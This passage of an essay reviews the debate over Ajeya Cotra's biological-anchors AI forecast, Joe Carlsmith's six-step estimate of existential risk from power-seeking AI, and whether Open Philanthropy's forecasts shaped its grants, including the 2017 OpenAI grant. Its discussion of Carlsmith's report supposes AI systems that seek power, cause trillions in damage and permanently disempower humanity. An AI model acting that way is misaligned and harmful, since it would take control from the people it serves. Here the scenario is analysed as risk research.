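Yudkowsky also answers a common appeal to humility in the essay. A character called Humbali tells him that he might be wrong, so he should spread his probabilities more widely and move his median later, towards Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky replies that a very wide distribution can be very confident. Someone whose median is 50,000 years away is in effect claiming a 99 per cent chance of no AGI in the next thousand years. He argues that being unsure of one forecast is no reason to move towards another unless there is some reason to favour the other. He made clear that he was criticising some of Open Philanthropy's defenders, and that Open Philanthropy itself had not argued this way.

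Yudkowsky's historical examples support his attack on the method more than his claim that the forecast is too late. As Alexander pointed out, Moravec's mistake was supposedly to expect AI too early. That precedent alone would be a reason to make Cotra's date later, so the case for an earlier date has to rest on Yudkowsky's view of how research progresses.

### What Karnofsky and others replied

Karnofsky responded within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), arguing that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the estimate. Cotra had estimated when one brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable, without assuming that deep learning would produce it. By then somebody might have taken that route or any cheaper one, so her date is something like a soft upper limit.

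Cotra had also thought the model would overstate the chances for dates only a few years away, because suitable data and testing might not be ready even if a project could afford the computation. She thought it would understate them for dates late in the century, because somebody would probably have found a different path by then. On balance she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She had therefore considered the possibility of a new approach, but gave it less weight than Yudkowsky did.

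A date can only work as an upper limit if the brute-force route would work at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the techniques of the day, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. Developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4 with large neural networks still trained by gradient descent. They have also changed the training and let models compute for longer before answering, so this progress does not cleanly refute what Yudkowsky wrote about an unchanged design. But it favours Karnofsky on the practical question of whether that line of research had much further to go.

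Karnofsky accepted part of the comparison with 20 watts. He wrote that he would take an estimate based on energy seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and was reaching insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels. He believed something like this was true of computation. He also thought it reasonable to expect human researchers to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had, which would make even the 10⁴³ figure relevant as a limit. This is a better argument for a limit than for a median, and Yudkowsky had mostly criticized the median.

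The two also disagreed about the precedents. Yudkowsky had cited "Platt's law", Charles Platt's half-serious observation that people always forecast strong AI about 30 years ahead. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years ahead. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, compared the law with a set of past forecasts and at first thought it held up. After Karnofsky objected, he fitted a proper trend line and agreed that it did not look great for the law. When he left out predictions of dates after 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The pattern is too loose to show that Cotra had tuned her numbers, but it is a fair reason to be suspicious of any forecast of about 30 years.

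Moravec's forecast may not have failed. Several commenters under Yudkowsky's essay checked *Mind Children* and found that 2010 was Moravec's date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain. He expected a $1,000 computer to have the same power by 2030, and wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028. Yudkowsky replied to one commenter that Moravec might have changed his argument between 1988 and a 1998 article, but the passage about 40 years comes from the 1988 book. If the commenters are right, the date for the essay's leading example of a failed biological forecast has not arrived, and the forecast now looks fairly good. Karnofsky had made a similar point without relying on this reading. He argued that even a prediction of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for 1988, compared with the common view that human-level AI was nowhere in sight.

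### Whether computation drives progress

The most technical replies were about the link between computing power and ideas. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He also argued that much of the progress in software came from having better hardware to experiment on, so forecasters should pay most attention to computing power.

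Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, asked how this could be true when no reasonable amount of extra computing would let an old chess-style search program match AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at Go. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm improves with more computation only within a certain range, and that new algorithms help largely by extending that range. If researchers usually find the next algorithm soon after they have enough computing power to run it, overall progress looks smooth even though no single method could have produced it. Kosoy thought it suspicious that one smooth relationship should hold across very different algorithms.

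Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, estimated that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 world computer chess championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over a thousand. But he added that the old algorithms could not have used enough extra computation to reach the standard of 2015. The example therefore gives some support to both sides, because hardware contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard but new algorithms were needed to reach the later one.

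Cotra replied to the test against the past. She defined the computation a task requires in a given year as the amount a large team of good researchers would buy if they had two to five years and could buy as much as they wanted at that year's prices. The team could invent new methods along the way. She thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more. Her answer is coherent, but it makes the requirement hard to measure, since no team gets a nearly unlimited budget to test it.

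Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, defended the framework but rejected the dates. He thought that 10³⁵ operations would probably be enough even with the ideas of 2020, and he treated the medium and long horizons as upper limits, whereas Cotra had treated them as central possibilities. His own parameters gave a median near 2030. Karnofsky knew several people who had read the report and put their medians 15 years away or less, while his own was about 40 years away. The model therefore did not push everyone towards 2050, but if reasonable users can get answers 20 or 30 years apart, most of the forecast comes from the judgements they put into it, as Yudkowsky had complained.

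Alexander was torn. To illustrate Yudkowsky's objection, he imagined a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and that ships keep getting bigger, and concludes that spaceships will arrive when ships are the size of the Moon. Alexander fudged the calculation slightly to get a date of 2052. But he was impressed by Shulman's argument, and by Cotra's evidence that human inventions usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's. He decided that the report deserved some weight, but saw little need to work out how much because it agreed with what he already believed.

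### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026, the model's growth rates could be compared with actual ones. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and attributed the error mainly to the model's assumed rate of algorithmic improvement. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model. Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with estimates from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

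Both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they left out the growing length of training runs. They also expected better algorithms to make each operation about 30 per cent more useful every year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. That is, Cotra expected the computing requirement to halve roughly every 30 months, but it was halving about every eight months.

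They had expected "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap and physical computation for the rest. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra used a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on image recognition, and nobody could work directly on a transformative system that did not exist. The adjustment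 was a mistake, but it explains only part of the error, because the true halving time was about eight months. Later research suggested that algorithms improve much faster on hard, unsolved tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

Other critics had noticed that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was a weak point. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two guesses. His main worry was the price of computing, but he mentioned in passing how little evidence Cotra had for her rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain quantities. If Cotra had given the halving time a wide distribution, she would have assigned more probability to early dates.

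Much of the rest of the forecast was right. Companies built enormous data centres, AI improved as they used more computation, and researchers could measure the gains from better algorithms on the same scale. Alexander did not see the kind of shift that Yudkowsky had expected to make such measurements useless. The closest was the 2024 move to letting models compute for longer while they answer, which sped up progress on long tasks, but he did not think it was large enough to count.

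Yudkowsky therefore deserves some credit, though less than the dates alone suggest. He had argued that the halving time was so poorly constrained that it could be adjusted to give any answer, and that researchers would find cheaper methods faster than Cotra allowed. But he had expected them to abandon the approach she described, and they mostly improved it instead. He had also allowed for this outcome, saying that if deep learning did lead to AGI, it would do so early. For that reason, Alexander called his reasoning "basically on the mark".

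The record is less informative about the anchors themselves. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. He could not tell whether this was good design or luck. Yudkowsky most strongly denied that anyone could estimate how much computation transformative AI requires. A correct forecast of data centre construction does not answer that objection, because nobody will know the requirement until somebody builds transformative AI.

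### Comparing the dates

| Forecast | Year made | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | 2052 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | "Well before 2050", no year given |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | About 2060 |
| Kokotajlo, using his own parameters | 2021 | Near 2030 |
| Cotra, personal view | 2022 | 2040 |
| Davidson's model | 2023 | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch's growth rates | 2025 | 2030 |

Cotra has since moved closer to Yudkowsky. Her later estimate implied a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. Alexander described 2026 forecasts as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Dates around 2050 or later came mainly from people who expected deep learning to stall. Judging by these newer forecasts, Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date looks better than Cotra's 2020 median, but none of the dates has passed yet and that judgement could change.

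Comparing medians also makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Cotra's model gave a 10 per cent chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031. If another forecaster had given 50 per cent and it arrived that year, that forecaster would have done clearly better, having given the outcome five times the probability. But Cotra would not have called the outcome impossible, and a factor of five would hardly show that the other forecaster had exceptional foresight.

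Yudkowsky's view is difficult to score because he gave so little to check. He wrote that naming particular years harmed clear thinking and that he had not tried to produce a median. Karnofsky inferred from the essay that Yudkowsky's median lay between 2025 and 2040. The most definite number Alexander could find was an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Yudkowsky had not made entirely seriously. Alexander wondered whether he was supposed to adjust his own beliefs towards "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it". One commenter objected that Yudkowsky could not show that a method never works without saying which other method had worked better.

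Yudkowsky wrote that the right reply to Moravec in 1988 was that his estimate was almost entirely irrelevant and the correct answer was "I don't know". He gave Open Philanthropy the same reply. He admitted that anyone who makes plans acts as if some dates are likelier than others, and that his own behaviour implied a median date. But he rejected the idea that a calculation could make such hunches reliable. In his view, people usually cannot predict when a new technology will arrive until about two years beforehand, and often not even then.

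This is a reasonable defence against the charge of evasion, but only for Yudkowsky's attack on Cotra's method. Someone who does not know when AGI will come has no grounds for telling others that their dates are too late. When Yudkowsky said that Cotra's dates were too late, he was competing with her as a forecaster. She had published her numbers, her weights and a spreadsheet, so other people could find her mistakes, as Crox and Alexander did when they identified the parameter that failed.

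Not knowing when transformative AI will arrive still has practical implications for a funder. Yudkowsky advised adopting a general policy that would work even with two years' warning or less. In 2022, Alexander doubted that the choice of date made much difference to how donors spent their money. He did not know of many promising 30-year research programmes competing with promising 5-year ones, and he thought anybody who had either could get funding almost at once.

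## Whether Open Philanthropy's forecasts steered its grants

Unlike Alexander, Yudkowsky came to believe that Open Philanthropy's AI timelines had greatly influenced its grants. In December 2025, he wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) that Open Philanthropy, and EA generally, had been badly wrong about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He thought these beliefs "were in control of funding", and that EA institutions had promoted them at the expense of beliefs he considered saner.

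People had often asked him in private what he thought of EA, and he felt guilty about giving answers that the other side had no chance to rebut. He therefore posted this part of his account on LessWrong and the EA Forum and asked insiders to contradict it.

### What would change his mind

As examples of the beliefs he meant, Yudkowsky cited Cotra's forecast, with its median about 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both were representative of its views, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to start from roughly those premises. His memory of these private conversations is his main evidence that the forecasts controlled funding.

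He asked for evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, that somebody who expected AI in less than 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10 per cent, had held real power over a substantial amount of money. Evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a view would also count. Either would surprise him.

He would not be surprised to learn that staff had disagreed among themselves. He thought an organisation could invite dissenters to give talks and come to parties and still base all its decisions on the majority's premises. For the same reason, he would not count EA Forum posts by mid-level employees as evidence. This rule is sensible for a question about funding, since an argument that never affects a grant does not help applicants.

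Yudkowsky also refused to count public statements that AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. He compared them to a well-dressed expert telling passengers on a sinking steamship, just as they begin to head for the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10 per cent chance of going down within a week. This exclusion is harder to defend, because a 10 per cent chance of AGI within 15 years may sound complacent to someone who thinks disaster is already under way, but it could still persuade a foundation to spend money.

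### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. He divided the argument that such systems would lead to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

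| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that will not seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
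| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Yudkowsky called this a blatant case of the "multiple stage fallacy", his name for a way of making almost anything look unlikely. The forecaster splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities. People are reluctant to call any single stage nearly certain, so each extra stage lowers the answer. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent will reach at most 26 per cent after six stages and 11 per cent after ten, whatever the subject.

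Forecasters also find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many of the reasons for optimism have failed, and the forecaster should judge the next step as if living in that world. Finally, the event may happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in the report. He argued that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, so leaving a claim whole can also lead to error. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. He also restated it in terms of humanity avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that these checks were of limited use because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also agreed that his total was a lower bound, and would have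 added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that skipped a step.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had raised the same objection within two days of the draft's appearance on the EA Forum. In a comment on Carlsmith (2021), *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed out that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too high. The world seemed to him to be heading for that disaster. If he was right, months of careful study should not have produced near-certainty of the opposite, and the method was probably at fault.

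Bensinger also thought that two public estimates together gave readers a skewed picture, though the choice behind each might be reasonable by itself. In 2016 Karnofsky had written of "at least" a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which gave the bottom of his range but not the top. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10 per cent, although Bensinger believed most safety researchers would have given a higher figure.

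Carlsmith answered that he was trying to give his best guess, and that erring upwards out of caution would also bias the estimate. His own conversations with specialists outside MIRI did not match Bensinger's description of what they believed. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, added that good forecasters of world politics often break a question into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive first event will lead to something dramatic.

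The charge of fallacy cannot settle who was right about the number. Raising only the third, fourth and fifth probabilities to 80 per cent would bring the total to about 25 per cent, so a critic has to explain why those steps are more likely than Carlsmith thought. Carlsmith got results from about 1 to 40 per cent with low and high values, and asked readers not to put much weight on the figure. His 5 per cent also includes a 35 per cent chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. If somebody can, the risk by his numbers is about 8 per cent.

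In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, Carlsmith added a note to the first page of his report, Yudkowsky's second example, saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The change put him on the other side of the line Yudkowsky later drew. The report had always carried a notice that it gave Carlsmith's personal views and not Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky would presumably discount the notice, since he was asking which views had influence, whether or not they were official.

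### What the people in charge believed

A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted much of Yudkowsky's description. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the researcher wrote that if one had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole in about 2020, they would be a median timeline of around 30 years and a 10 per cent chance of ruin.

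Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said that in November 2021, and for several years before, he had put the probability of transformative AI at no less than 10 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He had added that he could sympathise with someone who said 40 or 50 per cent for 2036. He now thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031, and accepted that his old forecasts might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. But he knew of very few people whose disagreement with him at the time had been both specific and closer to the truth, and he named Kokotajlo as one.

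Karnofsky's dates therefore support Yudkowsky's account of what the leadership expected, but his view of the danger does not. In August 2022 he had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90. Karnofsky, who was in charge of the relevant grants, had thus publicly rejected the low estimate before ChatGPT was released. Yudkowsky replied that this was still no help to passengers on a sinking ship, and that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Another participant thought Karnofsky had plainly meant something catastrophic.

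Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford EA", citing the philosopher William MacAskill as an example. MacAskill agreed that his own dates had been wrong, but said nobody should treat him as a stand-in for Oxford. His colleague Toby Ord revisited an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each of whom drew a curve of their beliefs about when AGI would arrive without seeing the others'. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these was 2034, only 17 years away. Ord concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford, and he clearly was wrong about what people there believed. The exercise is not evidence of who controlled grants, though MacAskill also remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff expecting AGI in 10 to 20 years.

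Some readers objected to the word "bad". Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could raise world economic growth tenfold, to 20 or 30 per cent a year. He still expected this in about 2045. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's half-serious remarks to imply that AI would be able to kill everyone by about 2028 to 2030, and guessed that Cotra would have said about 2056. The commenter reckoned that Yudkowsky would prove closer if AI gained this ability before 2037, and thought that about 55 per cent likely. Yudkowsky repeated that the better answer was "I don't know".

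### How a late forecast can produce early-arrival grants

Open Philanthropy's grants might have been sound even if its forecast dates were bad. Karnofsky argued that predicting well and deciding well are different skills. A trader has to know whether to buy a share and how to limit losses if the purchase goes wrong, and can often do both without carefully forecasting the share's price. Karnofsky had repeatedly asked himself what Open Philanthropy should be doing if it had ten, five or three years, and tried to make sure it was doing those things. He thought a 10 to 50 per cent chance by 2036 was ample reason for urgency.

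Karnofsky also thought that following the people who forecast the earliest dates would often have led to worse decisions. As he remembered it, many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some treated the amount of money spent as a goal in itself. He is judging his own record here, but his claim about policy is specific enough for critics to dispute.

Buck Shlegeris argued more generally that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios where advanced AI arrives earlier and poses more risk than in the organization's typical forecast. Many staff believed they could make more difference in those scenarios, so the scenarios influenced grants out of proportion to their probability.

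Suppose a funder sees a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI within 15 years, and believes a dollar spent now does five times as much good if that happens. The early scenario contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the dollar's expected value and the late scenario contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so more than half the value comes from the scenario the funder considers unlikely. For another funder who sees a 50 per cent chance, the figures are 2.5 and 0.5, and the early scenario supplies over 80 per cent of the value. The two funders might well approve many of the same grants, but they would probably disagree about how much to spend this year and about slow projects such as funding doctorates.

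As evidence, Shlegeris cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that his belief in a better than 10 per cent chance of advanced AI within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked the cause. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. This is good evidence because Karnofsky gave it as a reason for spending money six years before ChatGPT, when he had no need to defend himself against Yudkowsky. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had not supported all his claims, and he offered less support for the part about risk. He also leads an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds.

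Yudkowsky was not persuaded, saying that preparing for an earlier sinking helps only if the passengers would otherwise have done less, which he doubted. He thought ChatGPT had changed people's minds and that Open Philanthropy's influence afterwards was very harmful. Shlegeris said that, in that case, his claims about grants did not bear on the question Yudkowsky wanted answered. Shlegeris had a point, because the post was about who controlled the money and Yudkowsky's reply was about whether it did any good.

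MIRI's history fits Yudkowsky's account poorly. Its largest grant from Open Philanthropy came in February 2020, before Cotra released her draft and more than a year before Carlsmith released his. The advisers in the 2016 review had thought MIRI's mathematics especially unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded soon, so a forecast of earlier success would have counted against MIRI. The forecasts may have affected MIRI's funding after 2020, as Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him, but a funder can also lose interest in a research programme for other reasons.

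Prieto (2022) described how Open Philanthropy staff often recorded predictions while investigating a grant, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. Staff can use such a prediction to judge a renewal without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, so this practice does not show that the organisation's long-range forecasts decided grants.

Open Philanthropy's forecasts probably mattered more outside technical research. A funder who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still pay for research as insurance, but has much less reason to pay people to warn the public. The former CHAI researcher thought the forecasts had made little difference to technical grants, but did not know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund efforts to persuade the public that AI was near and dangerous. The researcher remembered few such projects being ready for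 funding in 2020.

### What Open Philanthropy published

Yudkowsky's other test was whether Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind a more worrying view. The best candidate is Tom Davidson's update of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Open Philanthropy published it about two months after ChatGPT's release, and a suspicious reader might wonder whether it had waited until predicting early dates was respectable.

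A former CHAI researcher who did much of the engineering for the model rejected this in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The researcher said that Davidson had the basic argument working in a spreadsheet by December 2021, spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and had a nearly final report well before ChatGPT. The researcher added that two months would have been remarkably quick for a dysfunctional organisation to notice the change in mood, reverse its policy, tell its staff and polish a long technical report.

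Together these replies make suppression unlikely. They do not meet Yudkowsky's test, because he asked what Open Philanthropy had promoted before ChatGPT, when Davidson's model was still unpublished. As the CHAI researcher recalled, an earlier report in the series had given dates well beyond Cotra's. A reader who relied on these publications in 2021 would have put the median at 30 years or more, though some people close to the organisation expected AI much sooner.

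One participant gave a reason for that gap. In 2018, this person attended a private talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it, without hearing that it was dangerous. The account is anonymous and names nobody, so it deserves only limited weight. If accurate, it supports Open Philanthropy's position on whether early dates influenced its thinking and Yudkowsky's on what the public heard.

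It is also unclear whether publishing Cotra's forecast discouraged belief in earlier dates. Kokotajlo, who had reached his median near 2030 by changing the parameters in her spreadsheet, wrote in the thread that he saw his work as building on hers. Yudkowsky suspected that Kokotajlo had started with an intuition and found numbers to match. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the forecast as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

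### How grantees might come to agree with a funder

A funder's opinions can spread even if it never gives orders. It may choose applicants who already share them. Applicants may guess what it wants to hear and adjust their proposals, or even their beliefs. People who never apply for a grant may adopt the opinions because the funder seems careful and well informed.

Yudkowsky suspected a mixture of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but did not try to estimate the share of each. He imagined funders telling researchers that AI was probably many years off and would probably not kill everyone, but that they would pay for some papers just in case. He expected papers written on those terms to do more harm than good. Shlegeris called this a poor model of the staff involved. Yudkowsky replied that this was how things looked from outside, and asked what the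 more complicated truth was.

The former CHAI researcher said someone from Open Philanthropy had once declined to tell the CHAI group their view on a question, because they did not want grantees to fit their work to the funder's opinions. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the group was far too opinionated to adopt somebody else's view.

The story is good evidence that at least one staff member knew about the problem and tried to avoid it, but much weaker evidence that the attempt worked. Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were public, so an applicant who wanted to please Open Philanthropy could read several hundred pages of its staff's reasoning. A programme officer who stays silent in a meeting can also still prefer like-minded applicants. The researcher acknowledged that grantees might have conformed anyway.

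MIRI's grants grew while it argued with Open Philanthropy's advisers, so not every grantee had to agree. But MIRI had a reputation and other donors before Open Philanthropy funded it, which put it in a stronger position than a new researcher with only one possible source of income.

Open Philanthropy's prestige may have mattered more than its money. The CHAI researcher had seen a great deal of deference to Open Philanthropy in some communities, but attributed it mostly to the staff's reputation as good thinkers. The researcher saw about as much deference to Yudkowsky among rationalists, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If the researcher is right, the same reports would have lost only part of their influence had they come from a think tank that made no grants.

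Open Philanthropy also had its own reputation to protect. Another participant had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy's staff consulted them about funding AI research, and that the staff worried about being associated with MIRI. This is only a rumour, but it fits Open Philanthropy's admission that it chose the size of MIRI's first grant partly for the signal it would send.

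On the EA Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the two reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and let others criticise the reasoning. He thought it was "kinda" a problem that the writers worked for a big funder, but a minor one compared with the benefit of having the discussion at all. Yudkowsky agreed that the reports were earnest, but argued that it is very hard to form beliefs about AI without being influenced by what pleases one's funders and friends, and that Open Philanthropy had not realised how hard. If he is right, Open Philanthropy may have been affected by the same pressure it might have put on its grantees. This could happen without dishonesty, so evidence of the staff's sincerity does not count against it.

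### The contest and the superforecasters

Yudkowsky offered two cases in which he thought people had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. One was a contest inviting entrants to challenge its views on AI. He said that all the prize money had gone to arguments that advanced AI would arrive later and pose less risk, as he could have predicted, although the organisation's staff later moved their own views the other way. He compared such criticism to telling Stalin that the country needs two Stalins, which looks like dissent but asks the ruler to go further in the direction he already favours.

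A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disputed how much this revealed. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had started the contest and then collapsed, and the commenter believed that Open Philanthropy would not otherwise have run one and was not excited by the entries. If Yudkowsky has described the prizes correctly, the pattern is still a fair reason to suspect that the judges preferred one conclusion. The better-written entries could also have happened to argue for that conclusion, and only comparing them with the losing entries could separate the two explanations. Open Philanthropy took over the contest after FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, so the contest cannot show what controlled Open Philanthropy's earlier grants.

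Yudkowsky's other example was about superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. He said a grantmaker could hire a group of them and hear that AI had a 1 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year.

The figure appears to be wrong. The commenter assumed that it came from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, checked the tournament's report, and found that the superforecasters' 5th percentile for this achievement was 2025, which means they gave it at least a 5 per cent chance. Paul Christiano, whom the commenter used as a guide to Open Philanthropy's view, had said 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky had said 16 per cent. The superforecasters were still the least accurate of the three, but their forecast was close to Christiano's.

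The superforecasters' spending forecasts are a better test of whether they were trying to please the funder. Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. According to the same commenter, the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Forecasters who wanted to agree with Open Philanthropy would have given much higher numbers, and a funder looking for agreement would have hired different forecasters. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that most of the world, including the superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI.

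Yudkowsky replied that the forecasters might have sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted them to disagree by forecasting later dates and lower risk, as it had supposedly wanted from the contest. The commenter pointed out that one could just as easily argue that Open Philanthropy would want outsiders to sound more alarmed than its staff, so that its own views looked moderate. Without independent evidence of what the funder secretly wanted, Yudkowsky's explanation could fit almost any result.

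He conceded that he should move somewhat towards thinking that the average superforecaster was even worse at predicting AI than Open Philanthropy, and had produced a terrible forecast in good faith. If so, he added, it reflected badly on the effective altruists who had held up the superforecasters as experts and asked why anyone should believe MIRI instead.

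## MIRI's objections to funding and working with AI companies

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit research group a little over a year old, and a seat on its board for Karnofsky. It had given MIRI $500,000 the previous summer. The OpenAI grant is the clearest example of trying to gain influence inside the companies most likely to build advanced AI and make them more careful, a strategy MIRI's leaders now consider hopeless. Funders can seek that influence through grants and board seats, and researchers by taking safety jobs. MIRI instead wants governments to stop the companies, a position it reached slowly. As late as 2021, Yudkowsky thought stirring up public fear of AI would probably backfire, and he was open to working with an AI company himself.

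### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), staff wanted to get close to organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted best. Vicarious might also have qualified, but it published too little for them to tell. They expected such organisations to be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making safety research respectable, and shaping policy if transformative AI seemed close.

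The board seat was the main purpose of the grant. Open Philanthropy thought money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that its case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with this proposal.

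When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the danger, but that keeping some breakthroughs secure might also prove important. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, though it expected some to appear.

Staff also expected readers to wonder why the grant was so large. They said that explaining their full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but gave some reasons. They were willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. OpenAI had other funding, so it would not depend on them too heavily. They also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought that being close to a leading laboratory would help them react to whatever happened.

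Their most revealing reason was that they thought AI safety would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. This supports Shlegeris's claim that Open Philanthropy often made grants with early arrival in mind, and counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the funding depended on late forecasts. It also shows that a funder could take early dates seriously without concluding that it should give more to MIRI, because a leading deep learning laboratory was an obvious place to seek influence if deep learning was going to succeed soon.

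### Complaints about the grant

Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this at the end of its explanation. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the text before publication, as MIRI's staff did with the text about their own grant that October.

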